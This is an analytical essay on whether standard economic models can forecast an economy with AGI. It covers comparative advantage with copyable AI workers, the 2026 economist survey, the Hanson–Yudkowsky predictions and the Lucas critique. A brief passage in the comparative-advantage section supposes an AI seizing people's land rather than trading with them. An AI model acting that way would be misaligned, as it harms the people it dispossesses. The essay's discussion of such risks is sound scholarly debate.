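At least one economist has described something like this blind spot in himself. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. When he did ask, he used ordinary economic tools. He supposed there were 100 million AI workers as able as people, and that their number doubled every year. In the textbook production function with an exponent of 2/3 on labour, doubling labour raises output by 59 percent if capital stays fixed (his draft says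 a third, which is too low). As investors add capital, output comes close to doubling every year.

His experience supports what Byrnes says about what economists neglect, but not what Byrnes says about their tools. Standard growth theory gives an extreme answer when someone starts from an extreme premise.

### The charge against technologists

Brian Albrecht, an economist, makes the opposite complaint in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026). He criticizes a scenario from Citrini Research, an investment research firm, in which AI replaces office workers, loans go bad and US unemployment reaches 10 percent in 2028. He thinks a few basic principles rule the scenario out "before the conversation starts", and that economists don't need new economics to analyze AI.

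One of these principles is that every dollar of output is someone's income. Citrini had described "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches the real economy. Albrecht replied that if labour's share of income falls from 56 to 46 percent, the owners of capital receive the difference and spend or invest it. Another principle is that when AI makes a service cheaper, people buy more of it, which stops layoffs from causing further layoffs forever. Albrecht also objected to predicting the fate of 160 million workers from stories about a few software companies.

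The accounting principle exposes a contradiction, because GDP can't rise while every kind of spending falls, but it can't rule out a slump. It held throughout the Great Depression, when output and income fell together, and it holds even when goods go unsold, because national accountants count them as investment in inventory. The argument about prices describes a tendency, and Albrecht grants that panics and downward spirals do happen. He asks anyone who predicts one to explain why the forces that usually stop it would fail, which is a fair request but a more modest claim than ruling the story out in advance.

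Both sides have tended to pick easy opponents. Albrecht was answering an investment firm's story about the next two years, so even a complete refutation would not affect Byrnes's argument about AGI. One of Byrnes's readers noticed that most of the economists Byrnes quoted were discussing AI as a tool and had made no claim about AGI.

Albrecht and Byrnes also draw opposite conclusions from the same principle, that there is no fixed amount of work. Albrecht argues that people will find new jobs, as happened when cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. Byrnes argues that there will always be something useful for another AGI to do. The principle implies that new work will appear, but not whether people or machines will do it. Until now people have done most of it because nothing else could. Albrecht therefore needs a separate reason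 to think that some of the new work will go to people, and Byrnes needs one to think that it will go to machines.

Even the record of new work depends on human tastes. Workers stayed in demand partly because customers kept wanting new kinds of things. One economist who teaches the introductory course suggests that if people had only ever wanted more wheat, more steak and bigger cars, machines might have made most workers unnecessary long ago.

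Other economists dispute Albrecht's view that the old tools are enough. In a March lecture, published by the Australian Treasury as *Rethinking economic foundations in an AI world* (2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh discussed eight standard assumptions that AI may upset. Many are about what economists can infer from what they see. A good essay used to show that a student had learned something, and a degree showed that they had passed a series of such tests. If AI can write the essay, economists lose one of their main ways to measure skill. This is a problem for anyone who prefers well-tested models, because AI could make the data used to test them less reliable.

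Leigh does not go as far as Kulveit, at least on contracts. In that part of his lecture, AI agents search, negotiate and buy on behalf of people, so he does not discuss what happens if they have aims of their own.

### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

The theory of comparative advantage explains why trade benefits both partners even when one is better at producing everything. It is a good test of the charge that economists and AI researchers apply their training selectively, because its premises are exact enough to check one at a time.

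In Albrecht's example, AI is 100 times as productive as a person at coding and 10 times as productive at in-person care. If a person can produce one unit of either in an hour, an AI can produce 100 units of code or 10 of care. The AI therefore gives up 10 units of code for each unit of care it provides, while the person gives up only 1. Both can gain if the person provides the care and the AI provides code in return, even though the AI is better at both jobs. If they trade one unit of care for 5 units of code, the person gets 5 units of code for an hour that would otherwise have produced 1, and the AI gives up 5 units of code instead of 10. Any rate between 1 and 10 units of code per unit of care leaves both better off.

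The theorem guarantees these gains whenever the two partners' relative costs differ. It does not guarantee a wage that anyone can live on.

The AI gives up 10 units of code only if AI time is scarce, so that an hour spent on care is an hour lost to coding. If a firm can start another copy, the first can keep coding. Care from an AI then costs the same as running a copy for a tenth of an hour, and nobody has a reason to pay a person more than that.

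| Cost of running one AI worker for an hour | Highest hourly wage for a person in care | Highest hourly wage for a person in coding |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $1 |
| $10 | $1 | 10 cents |
| $1 | 10 cents | 1 cent |

The person does better in care than in coding in every row, so comparative advantage holds throughout the table. Only the top row has a wage above the US federal minimum of $7.25. Kulveit makes this point with a more extreme wage, 10,000 times below the legal minimum, and adds that small frictions can then eliminate the job. Hiring and supervising a person takes time and money, which no employer would spend on a job paying 10 cents an hour.

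The cost of an AI worker depends on how scarce they are. While chips are in short supply, firms bid up the price of machine time until it matches the value of the most valuable work machines can do, and people's wages can stay high. As factories make more chips, the price falls towards the cost of making and running them. Wages therefore depend largely on whether the supply of machines grows faster than people find new uses for them, and comparative advantage doesn't affect which happens faster. David Ricardo, who made the theory famous, took the number of workers on each side as given, which was reasonable for trade between England and Portugal because neither country could manufacture workers.

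Cheap machines also lower prices, which supports Albrecht's argument. In every row of the table, a carer who earns a tenth of the cost of a machine hour can still buy 10 units of code with an hour's pay. The danger comes from things that people and machines both need but whose supply is fixed, such as land. If machines can use land more profitably than farmers can, food becomes expensive relative to an hour of care. The theorem implies only that people are better off trading than not trading, and someone with no land or tools may starve without trade.

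The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a partner will prefer trade to seizure. Byrnes's last complaint is that textbooks compare trade with isolation and leave out killing people and taking their possessions. In the example, the AI gains at most 9 units of code on each unit of care it buys. It might gain more by taking the person's land, if it could do so for less than the land was worth. Many economists study war and theft, but the textbook calculation assumes that something prevents both. Byrnes points to colonialism, in which one side often had the power to take what it wanted. Still, this gap in the theorem isn't evidence that AI would seize anything. That depends on AI systems' goals and who could stop them, and Byrnes needs separate evidence for his pessimism about both.

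Albrecht uses the theorem with some care. He says that wages may fall in the affected tasks, and he claims only that human labour matters now and will still matter in 2028. Kulveit describes a less careful argument, in which some economists treat AI as capital that firms can buy and replicate, then appeal to comparative advantage to show that people will keep their economic value. The second step reassures workers only if firms can't replicate AI freely. Economists who argue this way are applying their training selectively in a strict sense, because they rely on copying in the first step and ignore it in the second. Kulveit gives no figures on how many do so.

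Byrnes is open to a similar charge. He faults economists for applying lessons from the human economy to AGI, but his own case against equilibrium depends on two such lessons, about the supply of work and about falling production costs. He may be right that those two carry over while others don't, but he should explain why, just as Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that Hanson should.

### The 2026 survey

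A few outspoken writers are a poor guide to what their professions believe. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, questioned four groups between October 2025 and February 2026:

- 69 economists, most of whom study AI, growth or technology;
- 52 AI experts, of whom 27 worked in the industry and 25 in policy research;
- 38 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions;
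- 401 members of the public.

The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour. Respondents first predicted what would happen to the US economy, all things considered, then predicted it again under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does the work as cheaply and reliably as people do. The instructions included a reminder that regulation or social norms could delay the use of such systems.

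On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the slow one 39 percent. The table gives each group's median forecasts.

| | Yearly growth 2045–49, all things considered | Yearly growth 2025–29, rapid progress | Yearly growth 2045–49, rapid progress | Adults in the labour force in 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
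| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

The median economist expected rapid progress to add one percentage point to growth in the late 2040s. That would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than they otherwise expected. Growth would still be slightly below its 1951–1973 average of about 4 percent.

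Training in economics can explain only a small part of why people expect moderate growth, because groups without that training expect it too. AI experts expected faster growth than economists, as Byrnes would predict, but their 5.3 percent is much closer to the economists' 3.5 percent than to explosive growth of 30 percent. The public and the superforecasters fell between the economists and the AI experts.

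The survey's design may have made the groups' forecasts more similar. Respondents entered their forecasts on screens that prominently displayed historical data, and Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have stayed too close to it.

The economists also did not assume that work would carry on as usual or that automation always benefits workers. Under rapid AI progress, they expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, and attributed about 10 million of the missing workers to AI. They also expected labour's share of output to drop from 55 to 45 percent and the share of wealth owned by the richest tenth of households to rise from 71 to 80 percent.

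#### Why so little growth?

The most common reason economists gave was slow and uneven adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that economists compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts thought GDP might stop being a relevant measure, which was also one of Byrnes's complaints.

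Cunningham argues that slow adoption would delay an explosion in output by a few years but not prevent it. Suppose AI doubles potential output every year, but adoption is so slow that closing half the gap between actual and potential output takes 20 years. Actual output would still be about 2.3 times its starting level after five years and nearly 50 times after ten.

The arithmetic is right, but Cunningham takes an adoption rate from technologies that raised potential output modestly and applies it to a thirtyfold gap, assuming that adoption will keep pace with a change of any size. By the fifth year, the economy would be adding more than its original output every year, which would require building all the factories to produce it. Economists who expect AI to spread like electricity are extrapolating from the same history, but on the assumption that AI will be about as large a change as the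 earlier technologies.

Some people defended their moderate forecasts by saying that AGI might either raise GDP or wreck it. Cunningham found a problem with this defence too. If it explained their forecasts, the pessimistic end should be lower under rapid progress than otherwise, but for 2025–29 it was slightly higher. The median economist saw a one in ten chance of growth below 1.2 percent under rapid progress, and the same chance of growth below 1.0 percent all things considered.

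### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

In 2025, Cunningham argued that the dispute was "about the AI, not about the economics". He thought forecasters mostly agreed on what very capable AI would do to an economy but disagreed on how soon it would arrive. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the spread in economists' forecasts into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
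|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome of a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome of a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the spread in growth forecasts comes from individual economists being unsure. About 98 percent of the disagreement between economists is about what growth would be within a given scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about economics, which contradicts Cunningham.

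That conclusion holds for the economists in the survey, but disagreement about AI counted for so little because they expected similar growth in all three scenarios. The median economist expected growth of 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. A quarter of economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Moving from the lower figure to the higher one adds only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. For someone who expects 30 percent growth under rapid progress, the same move would add almost 4 points. Beliefs about AI progress therefore matter far more to the forecasts of people who expect explosive growth, and few of them were in the sample. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10 percent when pooling the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers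 would not dominate, though some experts had predicted growth well above that.

Respondents may also have pictured different kinds of AI when they read the same description. Karger and colleagues report that those who departed from the text mostly assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. The researchers take this shared pattern as a sign that people understood the scenarios in much the same way. But if many respondents assumed slower progress in robotics, the 3.5 percent forecast is for a milder future than the one described. Two economists could also agree that AI will pass the threshold for rapid progress by 2030 but disagree about how far it will go in the next twenty years, and the analysis would count that as a disagreement about economics.

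Cunningham calls the survey's "most tasks" fairly close to the "every task" in his definition of AGI. But if some tasks are weak links, the last few that AI can't do can hold back the whole economy. An economist could therefore accept everything Cunningham says about AGI and still forecast moderate growth for the survey's rapid scenario.

Some of the widest disagreements are between economists. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.71 percent gain over ten years with Anton Korinek's scenarios, in which growth reaches as much as 18 percent a year. Both are economists who published through the same economics institute, so their training can't explain the gap. Acemoglu assumes AI that can do a limited set of tasks, while Korinek's high figure is for an economy after AGI, which fits Cunningham's diagnosis well.

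In the survey, too, economists often differed more from each other than from the other groups. Under rapid progress, the middle half of their forecasts for 2025–29 spanned 1.6 points, from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, while the medians of the four groups were at most 0.4 points apart. For 2045–49, the medians were up to 1.8 points apart. A forecaster's group seems to matter more at long range, where there is less evidence to keep forecasts close together.

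### Newer surveys

Later surveys have produced somewhat higher forecasts, but none repeats the March study closely enough to show that economists have changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on a separate panel questioned in June and July 2026. Under rapid progress, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, with a one in ten chance of 10 percent or more. That is higher than the 3.5 percent economists forecast in March, but the new panel also includes computer scientists and people from the AI industry. The AI experts in the March study had already forecast 5.3 percent for the United States.

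An earlier round of the same panel is more informative. In February, its members thought rapid AI progress more likely than respondents to the March study had, yet Karger and colleagues found little difference between the two groups' economic forecasts. People would give such similar forecasts if they thought AI progress had little effect on growth, or if they started from past growth rates and adjusted them only slightly, whatever they believed about AI.

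In an October Financial Times survey of 94 economists about the next ten years, 54 percent expected AI to raise growth and productivity significantly in many or nearly all of the G20 economies, and the survey pointed to no mass unemployment (聯合新聞網, *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*). "Significantly" could mean half a percentage point or ten, so the answers fit almost any of the models in dispute. Opinion on jobs may be shifting. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, cites a New York Times report that economists, long sceptical of AI's effect on employment, were starting to take possible disruption seriously.

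### What the evidence can show about motive

A survey can record what people predict and the reasons they give, but it can't show why they found those reasons convincing. An economist who mentions the slow spread of electricity may have weighed that history fairly, or may have looked for it after deciding that growth had to stay normal, and the written answer would be the same either way. To detect selective application, researchers would have to show the same people one principle in two cases, one where its implication is welcome and one where it is unwelcome, which the March survey didn't do.

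The survey by Karger and colleagues also sampled only a small part of both professions. About 3 percent of the experts they contacted completed it, and only 2 of the 69 economists came from the list of well-known ones. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for whatever makes a person willing to spend eight hours on such questions.

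Studies in which many teams analyse the same data come closer to testing motive, because researchers can compare the analysts' recorded opinions with their results. In the experiment by Breznau and colleagues on immigration and social policy, the teams' prior beliefs barely predicted what they found. More than 95 percent of the variation in results remained unexplained, even after the organizers had catalogued every decision they could identify. Borjas and Breznau later reported a link between the teams' ideology and their results, but it was no longer statistically significant after Auspurg and Brüderl corrected the data. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that opinions determine the choice of model.

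Forecasters of an AGI economy have far less data to constrain them than those teams had, so opinions could play a larger part, but so could habit and professional incentives. An economist who works on advanced AI told Kulveit that referees hate unfamiliar set-ups and journal editors avoid risks, while small changes to established models are much easier to publish. If so, published models could lean towards familiar conclusions even if every author chose a model in good faith.

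## How have models fared when carried into new conditions?

Some economic models have predicted well in conditions outside their data, but a close fit to familiar data has been a poor guide to which ones would. The best evidence comes from forecasts made before the event and from tests on data kept out of the fitting. Because modellers usually revise a model until it fits, as Todd and Wolpin (2023) point out in *The Best of Both Worlds*, a good fit to the same data proves little.

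### Forecasting riders for a railway that had not opened

In the early 1970s, workers were building BART (Bay Area Rapid Transit), an electric railway around San Francisco. Planners then mostly used gravity models, in which the number of trips between two districts rises with their populations and falls with travel time. These models couldn't predict how commuters would respond to a kind of transport the area didn't have. The economist Daniel McFadden and his team instead modelled the choices of individual travellers (McFadden 2002, *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*).

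The team described each way of getting to work by features such as cost, waiting time and the walk to the stop. Data on existing trips showed how people traded these features off, which gave each option a score, V. In the logit model that McFadden used, the chance that a traveller picks option i is

P(i) = e^(Vᵢ) / (the sum of e^V over all options).

If driving scores 2 and the bus scores 1, for example, 73 percent of people drive and 27 percent take the bus. A planned railway gets its score from its expected fares and travel times. If the railway scores 0, the formula predicts that 9 percent will take the train, 67 percent will drive and 24 percent will take the bus.

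McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, made its forecast, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running.

| Way of getting to work | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

The official forecast for BART was about 15 percent. McFadden says it was loosely based on a gravity model, "with a dollop of BART boosterism".

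He also admits that his own team's near-perfect BART forecast was partly luck. The team overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, so it underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. Its bus forecast was 22 percent too high, and its forecasts for driving alone and carpooling were off by 5 to 7 percent. With errors of that size, the BART forecast would have been off by 0.3 to 1.4 points, still far less than the official forecast's error.

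The logit formula may have contributed to the error on buses. In the example above, the train takes the same proportion of riders, 9 percent, from cars and from buses. If a train is more like a bus than a car, it should take a larger share of bus riders than of drivers. A formula that doesn't account for this will predict too many bus riders and too few drivers, as McFadden's did.

### Predicting the effect of a school subsidy

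In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families if their children went to school regularly. The payments and the programme's other benefits together added about a quarter to the average family's income. The government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the payments and 186 to serve as a comparison. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to predict the programme's effect using only data from families who had not received it.

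No such family had ever been paid for sending a child to school, so the data contained no subsidies to extrapolate from. But the wages that children could earn varied. Let y be the parents' income, w the child's possible wage and b the subsidy. A family has y + b to spend if the child goes to school and y + w if the child works. An unsubsidized family with income y + b and a possible child wage of w − b faces exactly the same choice. If parents earn 100 pesos, a child could earn 30 and the subsidy is 10, the modeller can learn from unsubsidized families in which the parents earn 110 and a child could earn 20.

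Todd and Wolpin built this idea into a larger model in which couples decide each year whether to have another child and whether each child studies, works or stays home. They fitted the model to data from the comparison villages and to data from the subsidized villages before payments began. For children aged 12 to 15, it predicted that about 75 percent of subsidized girls and 77 percent of subsidized boys would attend school, both within one percentage point of the actual rates.

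The model was less accurate in predicting how much of that attendance the subsidy had caused. For girls, one version of the prediction was a rise of 10.1 points, within the experiment's range of 7.9 to 10.3. The model predicted a similar rise for boys, but the experiment found smaller effects, mostly too small to distinguish from zero. Among children who had fallen behind but finished sixth grade, the model overpredicted attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys.

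Two errors also partly cancelled out. The model tended to predict attendance a few points too low for unsubsidized children of this age, so if its prediction with the subsidy was right, it must have exaggerated the subsidy's effect. Todd and Wolpin reduced this problem by subtracting actual rather than predicted attendance when they calculated the effect.

The algebra also assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of their child's wages. Another team, which fitted its model to both subsidized and unsubsidized families, found that the subsidy raised enrolment much more than an equal cut in wages would have. Todd and Wolpin's predictions may therefore have been close despite a mistaken assumption.

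The published version, by Wolpin and Todd (2006), reports that the predictions track the experimental results, which is a fair description for girls and for overall attendance. The test was less strict than McFadden's, though. Todd had already co-written a study of the programme's effects in 2000, so the researchers probably knew roughly what answer to expect and could have chosen a model with it in mind, even though they kept data out of the fitting.

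Earlier tests of this kind had mixed results. Todd and Wolpin describe a study of a firm that offered older workers a bonus to retire, in which a model of how workers plan ahead predicted departures better than a purely statistical one. A similar model of young men's careers predicted white-collar employment more accurately than a statistical one, but blue-collar employment less accurately.

### Economic theory and machine learning on new lotteries

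Economists can now also use machine learning, which finds patterns in data without a theory of how people behave. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes that it predicts some things better than classic economic models, including how people bargain and their future jobs and wages. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, tested whether that advantage lasts in new settings.

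Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories with two machine-learning methods on 44 sets of experimental data, each from a different group of people, such as students in one country. Participants had said what guaranteed payment they would consider as good as a lottery, for example a 50% chance of winning $10. Their version of expected utility theory has one parameter, which measures how much people dislike risk. Cumulative prospect theory has up to four, and also allows people to treat losses differently from gains and to misjudge probabilities. The first machine-learning method, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts lotteries by a series of yes-or-no questions. The second, kernel regression, predicts mainly from similar lotteries in the data.

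They first fitted each method to some answers from a group and tested it on other answers from the same group. Both machine-learning methods narrowly beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups.

To measure transfer, they fitted each method to one group and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of groups. They took the 5th and 95th percentiles of each method's errors as a range. If a new group resembles the old ones as a random draw would, its error should have at least an 86 percent chance (0.9 × 43/45) of falling in that range. The ranges had similar lower ends across methods but different upper ends.

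| | Average error within a group (random forest = 1) | 95th percentile of error in a new group | Same, as a multiple of the best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.21 | $16.41 | 2.1 |
| Prospect theory, four parameters | 1.06 | $15.99 | 2.6 |
| Random forest | 1 | $31.39 | 6.4 |

The "best achievable" error is the lowest that any of the methods reached when fitted directly to the new group. By that measure, the three methods' ranking within a group is reversed in bad transfers. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35 percent of transfers, but rarely by much, while its error was sometimes more than 30 times as large. The theories' main advantage was that they avoided very bad predictions.

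Andrews and colleagues tested whether overfitting explained this result, that is, whether the flexible methods had learned quirks of one group that other groups don't share. They used data from 30 countries where people had judged almost exactly the same lotteries. The theories and the flexible methods had nearly identical raw errors on these data, so differences between people were not the main problem. When the researchers instead fitted each method to one lottery and tested it on others, the theories' advantage was even larger than before.

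Their simplest example shows why. Suppose people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3, and a decision tree and expected utility theory are each fitted to that single fact. Each is then used to predict the value of a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of one in ten and $10 otherwise. The theory predicts just under $11, while the tree predicts $3, the only value in its training data. Nobody would accept $3 in place of a lottery that pays at least $10, but the tree cannot represent that.

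The range of the training data mattered too. In three groups, every lottery had the same pair of prizes and only the odds varied. When the researchers trained on one of these groups, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times when they trained on any other group. Training on three groups at once also narrowed the gap. These results come from small statistical methods trained on little data, so they don't show that economic theory would transfer better than a large neural network trained on much of the internet.

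The study gives some support to Hanson's rule, "test near, apply far", since the theories had decades of testing behind them and carried over better. But both theories had been developed for choices like these. The 86 percent figure also assumes that new groups don't differ from old ones in a predictable way, which excludes trends over time. Andrews and colleagues relaxed this assumption by letting the groups have unequal weights, and prospect theory still had the smaller worst-case error. However, reweighting familiar groups cannot represent a group unlike any of them, and forecasts of an economy with AGI concern such a case.

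### Scoring the 2008 predictions

About fifteen years after Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate, a reviewer on an online forum scored their predictions. To avoid picking only good or bad ones, the reviewer used a single collection of their arguments from 2008 to 2013, roughly 700 pages long, and kept the predictions on which strong evidence had since appeared. For each, the reviewer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. The answer seemed fairly clear on five questions.

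| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before software copies of human brains? | Probably not | Yes | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one AI system help others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
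| Does powerful AI need enormous computing power? | It matters a great deal | Algorithms matter more | Hanson |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better, but thought that other ways of weighting the questions could support anything from a draw to a large win. Hanson won three of the five questions and lost two, which is the closest possible result without ties. Two of his three wins were on nearly the same question, so the score is very weak evidence that he is the better forecaster.

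The sources of the predictions are more informative. Hanson's two correct predictions about sharing came from a pattern economists know well, in which a new technology first appears in many incompatible versions and then settles on one. Neural networks followed that pattern. His mistake about Cyc came from trusting a lesson that its creator, Douglas Lenat, had drawn from an earlier program. Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power came partly from reasoning about evolution and brain size. The reviewer took this as support for relying on ideas that have already made successful predictions, but the support is limited because the reviewer knew the outcomes before deciding what each man had predicted.

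#### The disputed verdicts in late 2026

One commenter sided with Yudkowsky on the question about sharing knowledge, because developers mostly train each new AI system without reusing an old one. Others replied that researchers can connect networks or average their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned. But averaging usually requires networks that started their training together, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that separately trained minds would in effect think in different languages.

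AI systems have gotten around this as people did, by sharing knowledge through language. Developers train models on text written by other models, and AI agents now work in large teams and exchange findings in ordinary language. The reviewer had thought AI systems were not yet agent-like enough to exchange knowledge, which is no longer true. Hanson is still right about whether knowledge spreads between systems in practice, though Yudkowsky was largely right about their internal workings.

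Commenters also disputed the verdict on computing power. In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as smart as a human's. One commenter defended Yudkowsky's emphasis on algorithms because he thought sending recent AI papers back to 2008 would have sped up progress more than sending back modern chips.

The verdict against Yudkowsky's guess looks sound so far, because nobody has run such a mind on such a computer, and in September 2026 OpenAI still named computing power as a limit on its research. It is harder to say how much of the progress came from algorithms, because companies improved their methods and bought more chips at the same time. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, better data contributed more than better designs.

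The reviewer considered two other topics too ambiguous for a clear verdict. One was whether AI would need the knowledge human civilization has built up. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that mastered the board game Go without studying human games. The reviewer leaned slightly towards Hanson because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing. One commenter favored Hanson more firmly, arguing that the leading systems imitated human experts and mostly didn't create new knowledge.

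The second half of that argument is out of date. AI systems have since produced original results, including proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, and they learn a great deal from their own attempts during reinforcement learning. Developers do start by training them on human writing, so Hanson was right that this inheritance would matter, but it has turned out to be more a starting point than a limit on what AI can discover.

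The other ambiguous topic was whether a few insights or thousands of small improvements would produce general AI. Yudkowsky expected about ten insights. He later recalled telling Hanson that complex designs should work across many fields, since people can design cars without a part of the brain for it. He said GPT-3 was simpler and more general than that. The reviewer couldn't find the car example in the debate. GPT-4's developers had described hundreds of small improvements, which the reviewer counted in Hanson's favor. A commenter, however, thought GPT-4 was mostly GPT-3 with more computing power and good engineering.

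As of late 2026, a single model can write software, solve physics problems and control a robot. This fits Yudkowsky's view that general abilities come together rather than separately, and fits badly with Hanson's hopes for Cyc. It doesn't settle how many insights were necessary, because neither man said what would count as an insight. Another commenter compared predictions like these to astrology, since people still disagree about whether they came true.

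Yudkowsky has conceded one large error. In September 2021 he told Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety work, that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. He concluded that reality can be more extreme than the cases he feels sure of. That lesson is reasonable, but the error also supports Ngo's complaint that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on the idea of self-improvement.

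The two men disagreed most about whether one AI would suddenly leave all others behind, and none of these questions tests that. In late 2026 several companies are close together in the lead, and the best downloadable models are only some months behind them, as Hanson would have expected. But AI also does a growing share of those companies' research, which is how Yudkowsky expected a sudden lead to begin. How well the two men predicted the years before AI outdoes human researchers may reveal little about how well they predicted the years after.

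### One change at a time

BART added rail service to a region where the commuters, roads and jobs stayed much the same. PROGRESA changed what it cost a family to keep a child in school. Modelers could describe each change using quantities that already varied in their data, such as waiting times or children's wages. Forecasters of an AGI economy often can't do this, for example when they ask what researchers who think a hundred times faster could achieve.

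The changes were also small enough for the researchers to treat the rest of the economy as fixed. Todd and Wolpin's model takes the wages offered to children as given. If enough children left work for school, employers might have to pay more to the children still working, which would weaken the subsidy's effect. Machines that could do most work would change wages, prices, investment and probably government policy at once, and each would affect the others.

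Published successes are a selected sample. McFadden's forecast is well known partly because it came close, and a researcher whose model misses badly has less reason to write it up. Strict tests have also been rare. In 1985 the economist David Wise fitted a model of housing demand to families who had received no rent subsidy, then checked it against families who had. Todd and Wolpin know of no one who did the same with a randomized experiment before their own study two decades later. Failures tend to become famous only when they do harm, as with the Phillips curve, a link between inflation and unemployment that broke down in the 1970s.

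Andrews and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting all 1,892 transfers, but they could use only studies with public data. In the worst 5% of those transfers, even the economic theories had errors more than twice as large as the lowest achievable, although the task was only to price a simple lottery.

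## When does knowing the mechanism justify extrapolation?

A forecaster who knows why a relationship holds can ask whether the same causes will operate in new conditions. Knowing the causes is a better reason to trust an extrapolation than a close fit to past data, but the forecaster must also learn enough about the new conditions to answer the question. Economists can already study some of the causes that would drive growth in an AI economy, because AI now does part of the research at a few companies. Other causes involve work that no machine has done yet, so economists still rely on assumptions about them.

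### The Lucas critique

For about a century, British wages rose faster when unemployment was low. In the 1960s many economists took this pattern, the Phillips curve, to mean that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas explained why the trade-off would vanish once a government tried to exploit it.

In his explanation, producers see their own prices before they know what is happening to prices in general. A baker who can suddenly charge more for bread doesn't know whether people want more bread or everything is getting more expensive. Baking more pays only if people want more bread. Since she can't tell, she bakes a little more. When inflation is higher than people expected, producers throughout the economy do the same, and total output rises.

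In symbols,

y = θβ(p − p̄).

Here y is how far output is above normal, p is the price level, and p̄ is the price level people expected. All three are in logarithms, so small differences are roughly percentages. β measures how much producers raise output when they think their own price has risen relative to others. θ is the share of a surprising price rise that they attribute to their own market. It equals τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of unexpected inflation.

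Suppose β is 1 and the two variances are equal, so θ is 0.5. If people expect 2 percent inflation and get 4 percent, output is 1 percent above normal. An economist who fits a line to many such years will find that each extra point of inflation adds half a percent to output. The government then raises inflation to 6 percent permanently. The fitted line predicts output 2 percent above normal, but once people expect 6 percent, there is no surprise and output returns to normal. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic and triples σ², θ falls to 0.25, and a surprise of the same size has half its earlier effect.

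A structural relationship stays the same when the policy, technology or environment under study changes. Lucas expected β to be fairly stable, because it depends on things like how easily firms can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. He also saw no reason for τ² to change with this kind of policy. The fitted line was not structural, because it depended on what people expected. A relationship can be structural for one kind of change but not another. For example, better storage technology might change β, even though a new inflation policy would not.

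Lucas also denied that a good forecasting record shows a model can predict the effects of a new policy. The forecasters of his day stayed accurate partly by refitting their equations and adjusting them whenever recent errors all went in the same direction. This works for a few quarters, while people's behavior changes slowly. The same caution applies to AI trends that forecasters re-estimate every few months.

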